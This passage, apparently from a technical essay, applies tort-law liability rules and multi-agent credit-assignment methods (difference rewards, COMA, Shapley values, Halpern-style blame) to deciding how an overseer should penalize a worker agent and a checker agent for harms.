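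The checker also has an activity level, which is the number of changes it lets through. The calculation for penalizing only the checker let it choose only whether to test, but a real checker can often reject everything unread. Under strict liability, a properly tested change costs the checker 1 for the tests and 2 in expected penalties, so it will reject every change unless it earns more than 3 for each one it handles properly. Under a negligence rule, it needs to earn only a little more than 1. Strict liability is still the better rule if the overseer can reward the checker with what each change is worth to the team, because the checker will then reject changes worth less than 3. If the overseer can't judge that value, strict liability will probably make the checker block good work.

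Shavell showed in a 1980 article that when two parties can both vary their activity levels, none of the usual liability rules leads both to choose the right levels of care and activity. Under a negligence rule, the injurer does too much of the risky activity. Under strict liability with a contributory negligence defence, careful victims expose themselves to risk too often because they know they will be compensated. Shavell also proved that no other liability rule based on the loss and the two parties' care can achieve this either. Suppose both take proper care, and let l be the expected harm per unit of activity. A rule makes the injurer pay q and leaves l − q with the victim. The injurer chooses the right amount of activity only if q = l, and the victim does so only if q = 0. Since l is greater than zero, no rule satisfies both conditions.

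Courts therefore must decide whose activity matters more. Shavell uses this to explain why the law imposes strict liability for keeping wild animals and for very hazardous activities, where the injurer is doing something unusual and dangerous while the victim is usually going about normal life. An overseer might make an agent strictly liable when it deletes a storage volume and apply a negligence rule to its routine edits.

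The choice of rule also affects how precisely the overseer needs to establish causation. Suppose that 2% of tasks coincide with a disk failure that does 100 units of harm and would have happened anyway. If the overseer blames the worker for these failures under strict liability, the worker's expected penalty per task rises from 2 to 4. The worker then declines a task worth 3.5, although the task's total cost is only 3. Under a negligence rule that works without error, the same mistake has little effect, because a careful agent is not penalized in either case. Shavell warns that this advantage shrinks when courts misjudge care, since wider liability gives parties more reason to take excessive care.

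### Who should bear the residual loss

Accident law has usually placed the whole residual loss on one party, the victim under negligence rules and the injurer under strict liability. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) ask when it would be better to divide it. Contrary to a long-standing objection from economists, sharing does not weaken the incentive to take care if only parties that met the standard of care can share the loss, because a party that falls short loses that protection. If the worker and checker in Case B each bear half of the residual loss of 0.4, a careful worker's costs are 1.2. A worker that skips its rehearsal bears the whole expected harm of 2.

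According to Carbonara and colleagues, the best way to divide a loss depends mainly on whose activity it would be best to reduce. Other things equal, a party should bear more of the loss if its activity is riskier or less valuable than the other's. They give an example where these two considerations conflict. A truck and a car collide although both drivers were careful, and the truck's journey is more valuable but also more dangerous. Putting the whole loss on the car's driver would encourage too much trucking, and putting it all on the truck's driver would encourage too much car driving, so the best rule divides the loss between them.

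How the two activities combine also matters. Cyclists and pedestrians on the same trail are more dangerous together than either group is alone, so it may be best to place the whole loss on one group and encourage it to go elsewhere. The same may be true of two workers editing the same database, if most of the harm comes from conflicts between their changes. Sharing the loss works better when a moderate amount of each activity is safer than a lot of one, as with some combinations of pollutants. The remaining considerations are whether the benefits of an activity grow or shrink as a party does more of it, and which party can best tolerate risk. Risk tolerance could matter to companies that have posted deposits, but it has no obvious meaning for a model in training.

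Carbonara and colleagues considerably revise the cheapest-avoider principle, although they present their work as an analysis of it and say the principle "stands untouched". Shavell's least-cost avoider is one party whose care is enough to prevent the accident. In Carbonara and colleagues' analysis, both parties have already taken care, the aim is to adjust how often they act, and the answer may be to divide the loss by percentage. The proofs mostly vary one factor at a time between otherwise identical parties, so they show which way to shift the loss but seldom how far.

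They also recommend sharing the loss as a fallback when a court can't measure the factors, but an overseer should be wary of that advice. If the worker alone decides how many tasks to take on, an even split charges it only 1 of the residual loss of 2, so it will keep accepting tasks that bring it 1.5 and cost the team 3.

Making each party bear the full residual loss would solve the activity problem without dividing the loss between them. Carbonara and colleagues consider this unworkable in accident law because a victim who receives no compensation has no reason to sue, but an overseer can impose penalties without a lawsuit. How the loss is divided matters more when the penalty is a forfeited deposit that has to compensate someone.

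### When the checker acts after the worker

The checker acts second, so the worker can anticipate its response. *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (Shavell 1983) studies accidents with this structure. Its main result is that a liability rule leads both parties to behave well if it makes the second party act properly when and only when the first has done so. This may not hold in an extension of the model.

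The "only when" part gives the first party a reason to be careful, though it may seem better for the second party to make up for the first one's carelessness. If the costs in Case A were swapped, so that rehearsal cost the worker 1 and testing cost the checker 6, the worker should rehearse and the checker shouldn't test, for a total cost of 3. If the worker has already skipped its rehearsal, however, the best remaining option is for the checker to test, for a total of 8 instead of 10 without testing. A worker that knows the checker will do this, and that it won't be penalized itself, has no reason to rehearse.

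The legal doctrine of last clear chance creates this problem. According to James's *Last Clear Chance*, it lets a negligent plaintiff recover from a defendant who had the last clear chance to avoid the injury. An overseer following the doctrine would penalize the checker, which acts last. With the costs swapped, the worker would do nothing, the checker would test to avoid an expected penalty of 10, and the total cost would be 8. In a more general model, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also find that the first party takes no care and the second always does, which prevents every accident but at an unnecessarily high cost.

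The doctrine happens to work in the original Case A, where the checker is also the cheapest avoider. In Case B it gives 3, because the worker stops rehearsing. The negligence rule still gives 2.4 in Case B, even though the agents act in sequence. The checker's tests miss a fifth of bad changes, and a worker that skipped its rehearsal remains liable when one gets through.

With the costs swapped, a negligence rule that requires only rehearsal also brings the total cost back to 3. The checker faces no penalty, so it won't rescue a careless worker. The worker therefore expects a penalty of 10 if it is careless, and it rehearses. In the model, the lack of a rescue does no harm because the worker never needs one. Real agents do make mistakes, and nobody would catch them under this rule.

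Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa describe a rule that keeps both the rescue and the worker's incentive. The second party is liable for the accident, but a first party that took no care must refund what the second spends on preventing it. With the costs swapped, a worker that skips its rehearsal would owe the checker 6, so it rehearses at a cost of 1. If it skips the rehearsal anyway, the checker still has a reason to test. The rule resembles an earlier proposal by the economist Donald Wittman. Courts would find this rule hard to apply, because they would have to order payments when no accident had happened. But an overseer that sees every task could deduct 6 from the worker's reward whenever it hands over an unrehearsed change that the checker then has to test.

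A refund is not quite enough in Case B, where the checker should test regardless of whether the worker rehearsed. A worker that skipped rehearsal would owe 1 unit, the same amount it would have spent on rehearsing, so it would have no reason to prefer either option. The deduction would have to reflect the 1.6 units of expected harm that skipping rehearsal adds.

### Which assumptions hold for trained agents

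Shavell assumes that parties are risk-neutral, so a 10% chance of paying $100,000 counts the same as a certain payment of $10,000. This assumption fits many training algorithms better than it fits people, because those algorithms are designed to raise average reward.

The models also assume that each party minimizes its own costs, taking the other's behaviour as given. That roughly fits a worker and a checker that are separate AI models with separate rewards. If a single AI model plays both roles under different instructions, penalizing the checker's mistake also changes the parameters that produce the worker's behaviour. The penalty might then make both more careful, which would be useful in Case B and wasteful in Case A. Even with separate AI models, if both learn at the same time, the best response for each keeps changing, and training may never settle at the predicted equilibrium. The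 negligence rule in Case B is fairly safe from this problem, because each agent does better by taking care whatever the other does.

A driver can learn the liability rule without having an accident, but an agent in training usually has to infer it from its penalties, which is hard if the overseer keeps changing which agent it penalizes. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue that penalizing the cheapest avoider can produce too little care when the parties can't observe each other's costs. Suppose that in Case A the checker's tests cost 1 on half of the tasks and 7 on the rest, and only the checker knows which. After each harm, the overseer penalizes whichever agent had the cheaper precaution. On the expensive half, the worker has the cheaper precaution, so the checker doesn't test. Because the worker can't tell which tasks these are, it compares rehearsing every time, which costs 6 per task, with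 never rehearsing, which brings an average expected penalty of 5. It therefore never rehearses.

The average total cost is then 6.5, because the cost is 3 on half the tasks and 10 on the other half. If the overseer always penalized the checker instead, the checker would test even at a cost of 7, and the average would fall to 6. An overseer that correctly identifies the cheapest avoider after every harm can therefore do worse than one that chooses which agent to penalize in advance and is sometimes wrong.

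Another assumption is that one party's behaviour doesn't alter what care costs the other. Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2002), in *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution*, drop this assumption. One of their examples is a driver whose weaving between lanes makes it more tiring for others to keep a safe distance. When only one side suffers the harm, none of the standard rules then leads both parties to take the right care, because liability shifts accident losses but not the costs of care. A worker could create the same problem by writing changes that are hard to test. Suppose clear notes would cost the worker 0.3 and save the checker 0.5. If the notes don't affect the chance of harm, a penalty for harm gives the worker no reason to write them. The overseer could require notes as part of the worker's due care, which follows the paper's suggestion that standards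 should cover all the effects a party has on others.

The final assumption is that a party can pay for all the harm it does. When it can't, economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A party that can lose at most w behaves as if an accident did only w of harm, so under strict liability it minimizes x + p(x)w and takes too little care. For a deployed agent, w might be its deposit. In Case A, testing lowers the chance of harm by 8 percentage points, so a checker liable for every loss will pay 1 for its tests only if its deposit is more than 12.5. If only the worker is liable, it needs a deposit of more than 75 before it will pay 6 to rehearse.

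Negligence rules can work with somewhat smaller deposits, because an agent that complies escapes the whole penalty. In Case B, if the other agent takes care, the deposit must exceed 62.5 under strict liability for the full loss, but only 50 under a negligence rule. Controlling how many tasks an agent accepts can require a larger deposit. The worker that gains 1.5 per task will decline tasks that aren't worth their total cost only if it stands to lose more than 75 when harm occurs.

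In training, a penalty can only be so large before it swamps the other rewards, as happened in the *RLNVR* experiments. Unlike a court, an overseer may also control how much reward an agent loses for taking precautions, so it can scale down that deduction and the penalty together. A penalty of 10 with a deduction of 0.1 for testing leads to the same choice as a penalty of 100 with a deduction of 1. But if the harm were a million units, scaling the penalty down far enough would make the deduction for testing too small to have a detectable effect on training.

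In that case, it is better to penalize the omission itself, as a regulator does when it fines a firm for skipping an inspection. A penalty just above 1 each time the checker skips its tests is enough to make it test, regardless of whether harm follows or how large it is. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favour fines for a related reason: an agent can't escape one by relying on someone else to prevent the accident. To penalize an omission, the overseer must know in advance which precaution to require and be able to tell whether the agent took it.

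## Measuring how much each agent caused

Under the causer rule, an overseer has to measure how much harm each agent caused. It can do this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that agent had behaved differently. The alternative, called the counterfactual baseline, might be the agent's absence, its average behaviour, or the best it could have done. Changing the baseline can move the whole penalty from one agent to another.

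### The difference reward

The difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had without one agent's action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give a version that replaces the action with a default one:

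D = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ₐ, cₐ))

Here r is the team's result, s is the situation, u is what all the agents did, u₋ₐ is what everyone except agent a did, and cₐ is agent a's default action. To compute it, the overseer restores the situation as it was before the agent acted, replaces the agent's action with the default, reruns the task from there, and takes the difference between the two results.

Suppose neither agent took care in Case A and a bad change did 100 units of harm. If the default is that an agent is absent, the worker's difference reward is −100 and the checker's is 0.

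The difference reward can still train the checker well, even though these numbers look like the causer rule at its worst. As Foerster and colleagues point out, the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's result. A checker that spends 1 unit on tests and stops a bad change scores 99. Over many tasks, testing earns it an average of 7 and skipping earns it 0, so it learns to test. That advantage disappears if the overseer uses the number only as a penalty after harm. The checker then scores 0 whether or not it tested, because the harm would have happened without it, so it has no reason to test.

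The absence baseline also leads the worker to choose the right activity level if the team's result includes the task's value and the cost of precautions. If the checker tests, a task worth 2.5 costs the team 3, so the worker's average difference reward for taking it on is −0.5. Under strict liability, discouraging that task required a separate charge.

The rerun is the hard part. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, distinguishes between feeding the old text back into a model, restoring the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment. To restore the environment for the worker and the checker, the overseer would need a copy of the database from before the change. Even then, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) warns that the other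 agents can respond differently in an altered run for reasons unrelated to the agent in question. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much the result varies by itself.

A text log is no substitute, because Zhang proves that we may not even be able to tell from a log whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a checker runs its tests only when the server is busy, the log doesn't record how busy the server is, and no harm ever occurs. The log then covers no tests on a quiet server and no skipped tests on a busy one, so it is equally consistent with testing preventing harm and with testing causing it.

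### Replacing the rerun with a learned estimate

Foerster and colleagues designed their method, COMA, to avoid both the reruns and the choice of a default action. During training, a separate network called a critic sees the whole situation and everyone's actions, and learns to predict the team's future result, Q. COMA then scores each agent by comparing the predicted result of its action with the average prediction over everything it might have done:

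Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′) Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′))

The sum runs over agent a's possible actions u′, and πᵃ(u′) is the probability that the agent would have chosen each one.

In Case A, if the worker doesn't rehearse, an accurate critic that can't see whether a change is bad would predict −3 when the checker tests and −10 when it doesn't. If the checker tests half the time, the average prediction is −6.5, so skipping scores −3.5 and testing scores 3.5. Because the score comes from a prediction, skipping counts against the checker even on the nine tasks in ten where the change was fine. This gives training a steadier signal than a penalty that arrives only after harm.

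The score for skipping a test depends on how often the checker usually tests. Skipping scores −6.3 if the checker tests nine times in ten, but 0 if it never tests, because its average is then already −10. Training can still work as long as the checker occasionally tries testing, which would then score close to 7. But an overseer who used COMA's score to assign blame after a failure would find a habitually careless agent blameless.

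COMA's critic outputs a value for each action available to an agent, which suited the StarCraft battles used to test it because agents there had few actions to choose from. A language-model agent can write almost anything, so an overseer would have to sample a few alternative messages and average their values, much as Foerster and colleagues suggest for continuous actions.

### The Shapley value

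An agent's effect can depend on who else is in the team, which is why the Shapley value averages it over every order of assembly:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes agent i, n is the number of agents, and v(S) is the value the overseer assigns to group S. In Case A, let v be the harm that a group could have averted by taking its precautions. Either agent alone would have averted 80 of the 100 units on average, and both together would have averted 96. Whichever agent comes first in the order adds 80 and the other adds 16, so each has a Shapley value of 48, the average of the two.

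This is easy with two agents, but each new agent doubles the number of groups. Jiang and colleagues count 7 runs for three agents and 15 for four. A team of 100 sub-agents, the size Kimi K2.5 reached, would need about 1.3 × 10^30 runs.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the reruns by analyzing a single run. A language model traces each scored item in the final output back to the agents whose text supports it, and the method computes Shapley values from those links. On 50 medical questions divided among three agents, the method used about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from the full calculation, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. The agents worked on separate parts of each question, which suits the method, and a team whose members revise each other's work would be a harder test.

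These errors can misdirect penalties. In one case all three agents failed to advise clearly against an unproven treatment, but the method put the whole penalty on one of them because of its hedged wording. An idle checker could escape blame altogether because it leaves little text to trace. The full calculation can also be unreliable, because a language model has to grade every group's output. When Jiang and colleagues graded each item three times, the verdicts disagreed for at least one group on 22% of items.

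For very large populations, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version of the Shapley value. The method moves agents gradually from a baseline to their observed behaviour and adds up each one's marginal effect along the way. This avoids listing groups of agents but assumes that the outcome changes smoothly, which is false for abrupt harms such as the deletion of a database.

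### How the baseline decides the answer

| Baseline after a harm of 100 in Case A, with no care taken | Worker | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is absent | 100 | 0 |
| The agent's average behaviour, if it takes its precaution half of the time | 40 | 40 |
| The agent takes its precaution | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value of the averted harm | 48 | 48 |

The Shapley value still requires choosing a baseline. If v(S) is the harm that occurs with only the agents in S present, the Shapley value is again 100 for the worker and 0 for the checker. The even split comes from defining v(S) as the harm that the agents in S could have prevented.

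*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* builds that question into its method by assuming that agents outside a group do their best to prevent the harm. In its main example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have stopped with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. If only the second car brakes, the chance of a crash is 0.6, and if only the first brakes, it is 0.2. The Shapley calculation gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both cars brake, so the method assigns it to neither.

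Both cars did the same thing, but the one better able to stop receives more responsibility. A causal measure therefore gets closer to the avoider rule when it compares what an agent did with the best it could have done. But it still ignores cost. The worker and the checker each score 80 in the table, although the worker's precaution costs six times as much as the checker's.

Comparing an agent with "the best it could have done" is also misleading if the comparison counts only harm and ignores the burden of preventing it. The checker could have prevented all 100 units of harm by rejecting the change unread, so by this measure its best action is to reject everything. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) has a similar example. A car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its present speed, 0.005% if it speeds up and none if it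 parks. If responsibility means failing to choose the safest option, the car is at fault unless it parks.

Their alternative is to hold an agent responsible only for increasing the existing risk. That works for the car but excuses too much in other cases. In another of their examples, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and an adviser picks a treatment that lowers this to 55% when another would have lowered it to 10%. The rule excuses the adviser, who hasn't increased the risk. It also excuses a checker that approves a bad change without testing it, since the change was already dangerous when it arrived.

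Roles can also set the baseline. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) discusses a flower that dies because nobody waters it. Either the gardener or the queen could have watered it, but only the gardener was supposed to, so only the gardener's omission counts as a cause. If the team's rules require the checker to test and don't require the worker to rehearse, the same reasoning gives the checker 80 and the worker 0. The avoider rule would give the same answer, but here the overseer had already decided who ought to act when it wrote the rules, and the measurement adds nothing on that question.

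### When an agent improves and gets more blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines inefficiency as the gap between the best average result a team could have achieved and the average result its behaviour produces. The marginal inefficiency of an agent or group is how much it could have improved the average result by switching to its best behaviour while everyone else carried on as before.

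The result can include the cost of precautions. If it does, and neither agent takes care, the marginal inefficiency per task in Case A is 2 for the worker and 7 for the checker, the same figures as in Calabresi's bribery test. In Case B it is 7 for each agent, but only 7.6 for both together.

The simplest way to assign blame, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call marginal contribution, is to give each agent blame equal to its own marginal inefficiency. In Case B, this assigns a total of 14 units of blame for a loss of 7.6, which violates validity, the requirement that total blame not exceed the inefficiency. The Shapley value assigns each agent 3.8 units, which satisfies validity and the stricter requirement of efficiency, that total blame exactly equal the inefficiency.

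Over-blaming is a defect if the penalty is a forfeited deposit, because the two companies would pay nearly twice the loss. It matters much less in training, where it is more important that an agent isn't blamed more for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this property performance monotonicity. If one agent changes its behaviour, the others don't, and the team's result is equal or better, that agent's blame must not rise.

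The Shapley value fails this test. In their example, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team gets 0.9 if at least one agent chooses 1. Otherwise, it gets 0 if both choose 0 and 2 if at least one chooses 2. At first both choose 0. Either agent could have raised the result to 2 by choosing 2, so the Shapley value assigns 1 of the lost 2 to each. Marginal contribution would assign 2 to each agent, for a total of 4.

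Now the first agent switches to 1, which raises the team's result to 0.9 and cuts the loss to 1.1. The second agent can no longer reduce the loss, because the result is 0.9 whatever it chooses. The first agent is therefore blamed for the whole 1.1, up from 1, even though it improved the result.

Something similar could happen to the worker. Suppose it adopts a new coding style that reduces bad changes from 10% to 9% but hides the remaining errors from the checker's tests. Rehearsal would require going back to the old style. Counting harm alone, the worker's Shapley blame per task rises from 4.8 to 7.8, even though expected harm falls from 10 to 9. The worker arguably deserves this for making the checker's tests ineffective, but if the checker wasn't going to test anyway, the penalty discourages a small improvement.

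A better formula can't fully solve the problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, equal treatment of agents that contribute equally, and zero blame for agents that contribute nothing. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* proves the last three properties for its own measure, so that measure must sometimes violate performance monotonicity. The paper does prove a kind of monotonicity, but it applies when the definition of the harm becomes broader and doesn't protect an agent that improves.

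Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It divides each possible group's marginal inefficiency equally among the members that make a difference to at least one group, and averages over all groups. With the new coding style, the worker's blame correctly falls from about 4.3 to 3.8.

| Method | Total blame never exceeds the loss | Blame covers the whole loss | Improving never adds blame |
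|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average participation | Yes | No | Only if the same agents still make a difference |

The condition in the last cell is important. In the two-agent example, switching to average participation lowers the first agent's blame from 1 to 0.73, but if the middle result were 0.1 instead of 0.9, it would raise that blame to 1.27. The method also leaves part of the loss unassigned, and Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that reduced penalties can encourage bad behaviour.

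Their experiments included a pair much like the worker and the checker: one agent steered across a grid, and the other could override it for a small penalty, based on a model of the first agent's behavior. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the overriding agent received the least blame when its model was correct. Under the Shapley value, it received less blame when its model was incorrect than when it was correct, so penalizing it by that measure would have pushed it to misjudge its partner.

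Marginal contribution failed in a different experiment, where four agents had to arrange themselves in a formation. When improving the result required at least two agents to change their behaviour together, marginal contribution assigned zero blame to all four, because none could improve it alone. The Shapley value still divided the full loss among them.

All these calculations assume that the overseer knows how each agent tends to behave, but often it has only an estimate. For such cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a requirement called Blackstone consistency, under which an agent never receives more blame because the overseer is uncertain. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that letting ten guilty people escape is better than punishing one innocent. The overseer can meet the requirement by calculating an agent's blame under every behaviour consistent with the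 evidence and using the lowest figure. In the experiments, estimates without this safeguard typically over-blamed agents, and did so more as uncertainty grew. With it, total blame shrank, and under marginal contribution it reached zero even when uncertainty was small. The safeguard makes sense for deposits, but in training an overseer would often do better to accept some random error than to lose most of the penalty.

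### When either agent's action was enough

Suppose two workers each submit a change that would corrupt the database on its own. Removing either change still leaves the database corrupted, so both workers have a difference reward of 0. Tests that change one agent at a time fail on the two planners in *AUDITA* for the same reason. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures how much moving agents restrict each other's options, and its measure has the same problem. When two agents accelerate towards a third from opposite sides, each scores 0 for trapping it. The paper accepts this as a limit of measuring individuals and recommends measuring the responsibility of groups.

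This matters more when the workers often fail together. If each worker independently submits a bad change on 10% of tasks, both do so on 1%, and each is the sole cause of harm on 9%. A zero on the shared failures then removes only a tenth of each worker's penalty. But if the workers are copies of one model and always fail together, the difference reward is zero after every harm, and neither learns anything from it.

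One remedy is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An agent counts as a cause if its action belongs to a set of actions that was enough for the harm but wouldn't have been enough without it. Each worker counts as a cause because its change was enough on its own. The test also counts an agent that copies another as a cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) considers a harm that occurs if either of two agents acts, where the second acts exactly when the first does. The best-known formal definition of causation, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, doesn't count the second agent as a cause, but a definition based on NESS does.

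NESS gives only a yes or no answer. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame* instead assigns each agent a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's action becomes decisive. For the two workers, k is 1, so each has a responsibility of one half. The Shapley value gives the same split, with 50 of the 100 units assigned to each worker. But the degree of responsibility measures how close an action was to being decisive, and may not reflect the action's size. Chockler and Halpern concede that in one of their examples, a person who dumped 900 pounds scores no higher than someone who dumped less, although intuitively the first person is more responsible.

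The formula also creates a bad incentive when it is applied to a sequence of decisions. An agent that would have made further mistakes after its first one was corrected is assigned less responsibility, because more changes are needed to avert the harm. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) modifies the formula so that an agent can't reduce its responsibility this way.

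Timing also makes causation difficult to measure. If one agent deletes a database and a second agent's delete command arrives a moment later, most causal measures will give the second agent a score of zero because it deleted nothing. The legal scholar Richard Wright's definition of overdetermined causation, quoted in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), covers pre-empted causes like this one as well as duplicate causes. For training, the overseer should penalize both agents, since only luck determined which command arrived first and the second would be just as dangerous next time.

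### Choosing a measure

An overseer can calculate more than one of these scores from the same reruns. If the scores differ widely, that is a reason to inspect the failure before penalizing any agent.

| Measure | Where it fits | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Training on every task, with a simulator or restorable checkpoints | All agents score near zero after a serious harm |
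| COMA's learned baseline | Training with a short list of actions and a critic that sees the whole team | The critic's predictions don't match reruns, or a habitually careless agent scores near zero |
| Marginal contribution | Training in which one agent's change of behaviour can improve the result | Everyone scores zero because the agents have to change together |
| Shapley value | Small teams in which the shares must add up to the loss, as with deposits | An agent's blame rises after it improves the team's result |
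| Average participation | Small teams in which over-blaming is unacceptable but incentives still matter | Much of the loss goes unassigned and agents become careless |
| Shapley value from a single run | Language-model teams that are too expensive to rerun | Repeated gradings disagree, or silent agents never receive blame |
| Degree of responsibility | Harms that several agents could each have caused alone | Large and small contributions receive the same score |

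## Measuring which agent could have prevented the harm, and at what cost

To apply the avoider rule, an overseer needs to estimate how much less likely the harm would have been if each agent had acted differently, and what acting differently would have cost that agent. Causal measures that compare what an agent did with the best it could have done provide only the first estimate.

### Discounting blame by cost

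Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, includes both. In one of the paper's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Bob's choice made all the difference to Tom, but people don't usually blame someone for declining to die. The paper therefore reduces blame according to the cost of the alternative:

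blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the harm was under the agent's action than under some alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than the agent's action, and it can include effort, time, emotional strain or danger. N sets how much costs matter and must exceed the cost of any available action. The agent's blame is the highest value across all alternatives.

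In Case A, either precaution alone lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 2%, so δ is 0.08 for both agents. If N is 10, the checker's blame is 0.072 and the worker's is 0.032. If N is 100, their blame is 0.079 and 0.075, so the difference in cost has little effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

For an overseer that wants a low total cost, a natural choice for N is the expected harm that the precaution prevents. In Case A that is 8 units, which gives blame of 0.07 and 0.02. Multiplied by the harm of 100, these become 7 and 2, the same figures as in Calabresi's bribery test. With a larger N, an agent can receive blame for omitting a precaution that wasn't worth its cost. For example, if rehearsal cost 9 units and prevented 8 units of expected harm, an N of 10 would still give the worker some blame for skipping it.

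The discount also helps with a problem in the purely causal measures, under which a checker could always have done "best" by rejecting every change. Suppose rejecting a change has an average cost of 20 units of lost work. With N at 25, the checker's blame is 0.02 for not rejecting and 0.077 for not testing, so the skipped tests determine its score. But if N is above 96, rejection determines the score again. N must also be larger than 20 once rejection is an option, which rules out the natural choice of 8. Subtracting the cost from the prevented harm is simpler, and gives 7 for testing and −10 for rejecting.

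The formula also depends on whose beliefs the probabilities come from. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings about patients with a heart condition. The doctor thought the risk was low, but they recommend using the probabilities the doctor would have assigned after reading the warnings. Similarly, if the worker warned in a note that a change was risky, the overseer should assess the checker as if it had read the note.

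### What a group could have prevented

This measure can fail when preventing the harm would have required several agents to act differently. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each can make almost no difference, and everyone's blame is close to zero. Two workers escape blame for the same reason if each submits a change that would corrupt the database on its own.

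They solve this by calculating blame for every possible group, using the same formula but adding the cost of coordinating. If the fishermen share no language, that cost is very high, so the group has little blame. The Shapley value then divides the whole group's blame among its members.

In this calculation, an agent's blame can be much lower when preventing the harm would have cost it more. In one example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes. One member believes that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and that members could have raised those chances by applying social pressure. Her blame is 0.073 if switching her own vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. An agent's blame can also rise because its teammates had worse options. When social pressure is less effective, the committee's total blame falls from 0.390 to 0.317,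 but this member's rises slightly, from 0.073 to 0.079, because her own vote matters more.

In Case A, the checker alone could have saved a net 7 units and the worker alone 2. Together they could still have saved only 7, because the best joint plan is for the checker to test and the worker to do nothing. Applied to these net savings, the group calculation, the Shapley value, assigns 6 to the checker and 1 to the worker. This is slightly awkward, because the worker shouldn't rehearse but gets a share because rehearsing would have helped if the checker had been missing. For training, it would be better to find the best joint plan and penalize only the agents that departed from it.

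The cost of coordination is hard to estimate. Friedenberg and Halpern say that a full model of how people might come to cooperate may be impossible to write down, so they assign a cost directly to each outcome that coordination could achieve. Estimating the cost may be easier for software agents, since they sometimes need only a few extra messages to coordinate.

### Counting safe actions without pricing them

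Other methods measure whether an agent had a safer action available but ignore what that action would have cost. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from the record of one accident. At each step, they let a group of agents take the safest available action while the others repeat what they actually did. From the next step on, every agent acts as safely as possible. They calculate the chance of an accident in each case and use the Shapley value to divide the reductions in that chance among the agents. They then scale the shares to add up to 1 and call each agent's share its degree of responsibility.

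They tested the method on simulations of three crashes from US government road-safety data. In one, a car hit a pedestrian while another car drove alongside. The first car scored 1 and the second scored 0. In another, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle. Either could have avoided the crash by stopping, so each scored 0.5, and a third vehicle scored 0. In the last, a car leaving a petrol station hit a truck on the highway. The car scored 1 and the truck scored 0, because the truck's only option in the model was to continue in its lane.

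These answers are sensible, but the method is biased against the checker, in much the same way as the doctrine of last clear chance. Suppose neither agent took care in Case A, a bad change got through, and the checker could have tested the change but not rejected it unread. At the worker's step, the method assumes the checker will test afterwards, so rehearsal lowers the chance of harm only from 2% to 0.4%. At the checker's step, the bad change already exists, and testing lowers the chance of harm from 100% to 20%. The checker's degree of responsibility is therefore 98% and the worker's is 2%, and swapping the costs of the two precautions wouldn't change this.

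Scaling the scores to add up to 1 also hides how much of the harm anyone could have prevented. If perfect behaviour would have lowered the chance of a crash only from 100% to 99%, the shares would still add up to 1. For larger teams, Niu and colleagues suggest first making a shortlist of agents that could have reduced the risk by changing their own action. This saves a lot of computation, but the shortlist would leave out both workers with equally bad changes, because neither could have reduced the risk alone.

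An agent can also prevent harm by asking for help. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) studies a system that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays and can pass uncertain cases to a doctor. The paper calls an error avoidable if the doctor would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. In the test, a stronger image model stood in for the doctor. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and it had flagged only 2 of the inevitable cases for review.

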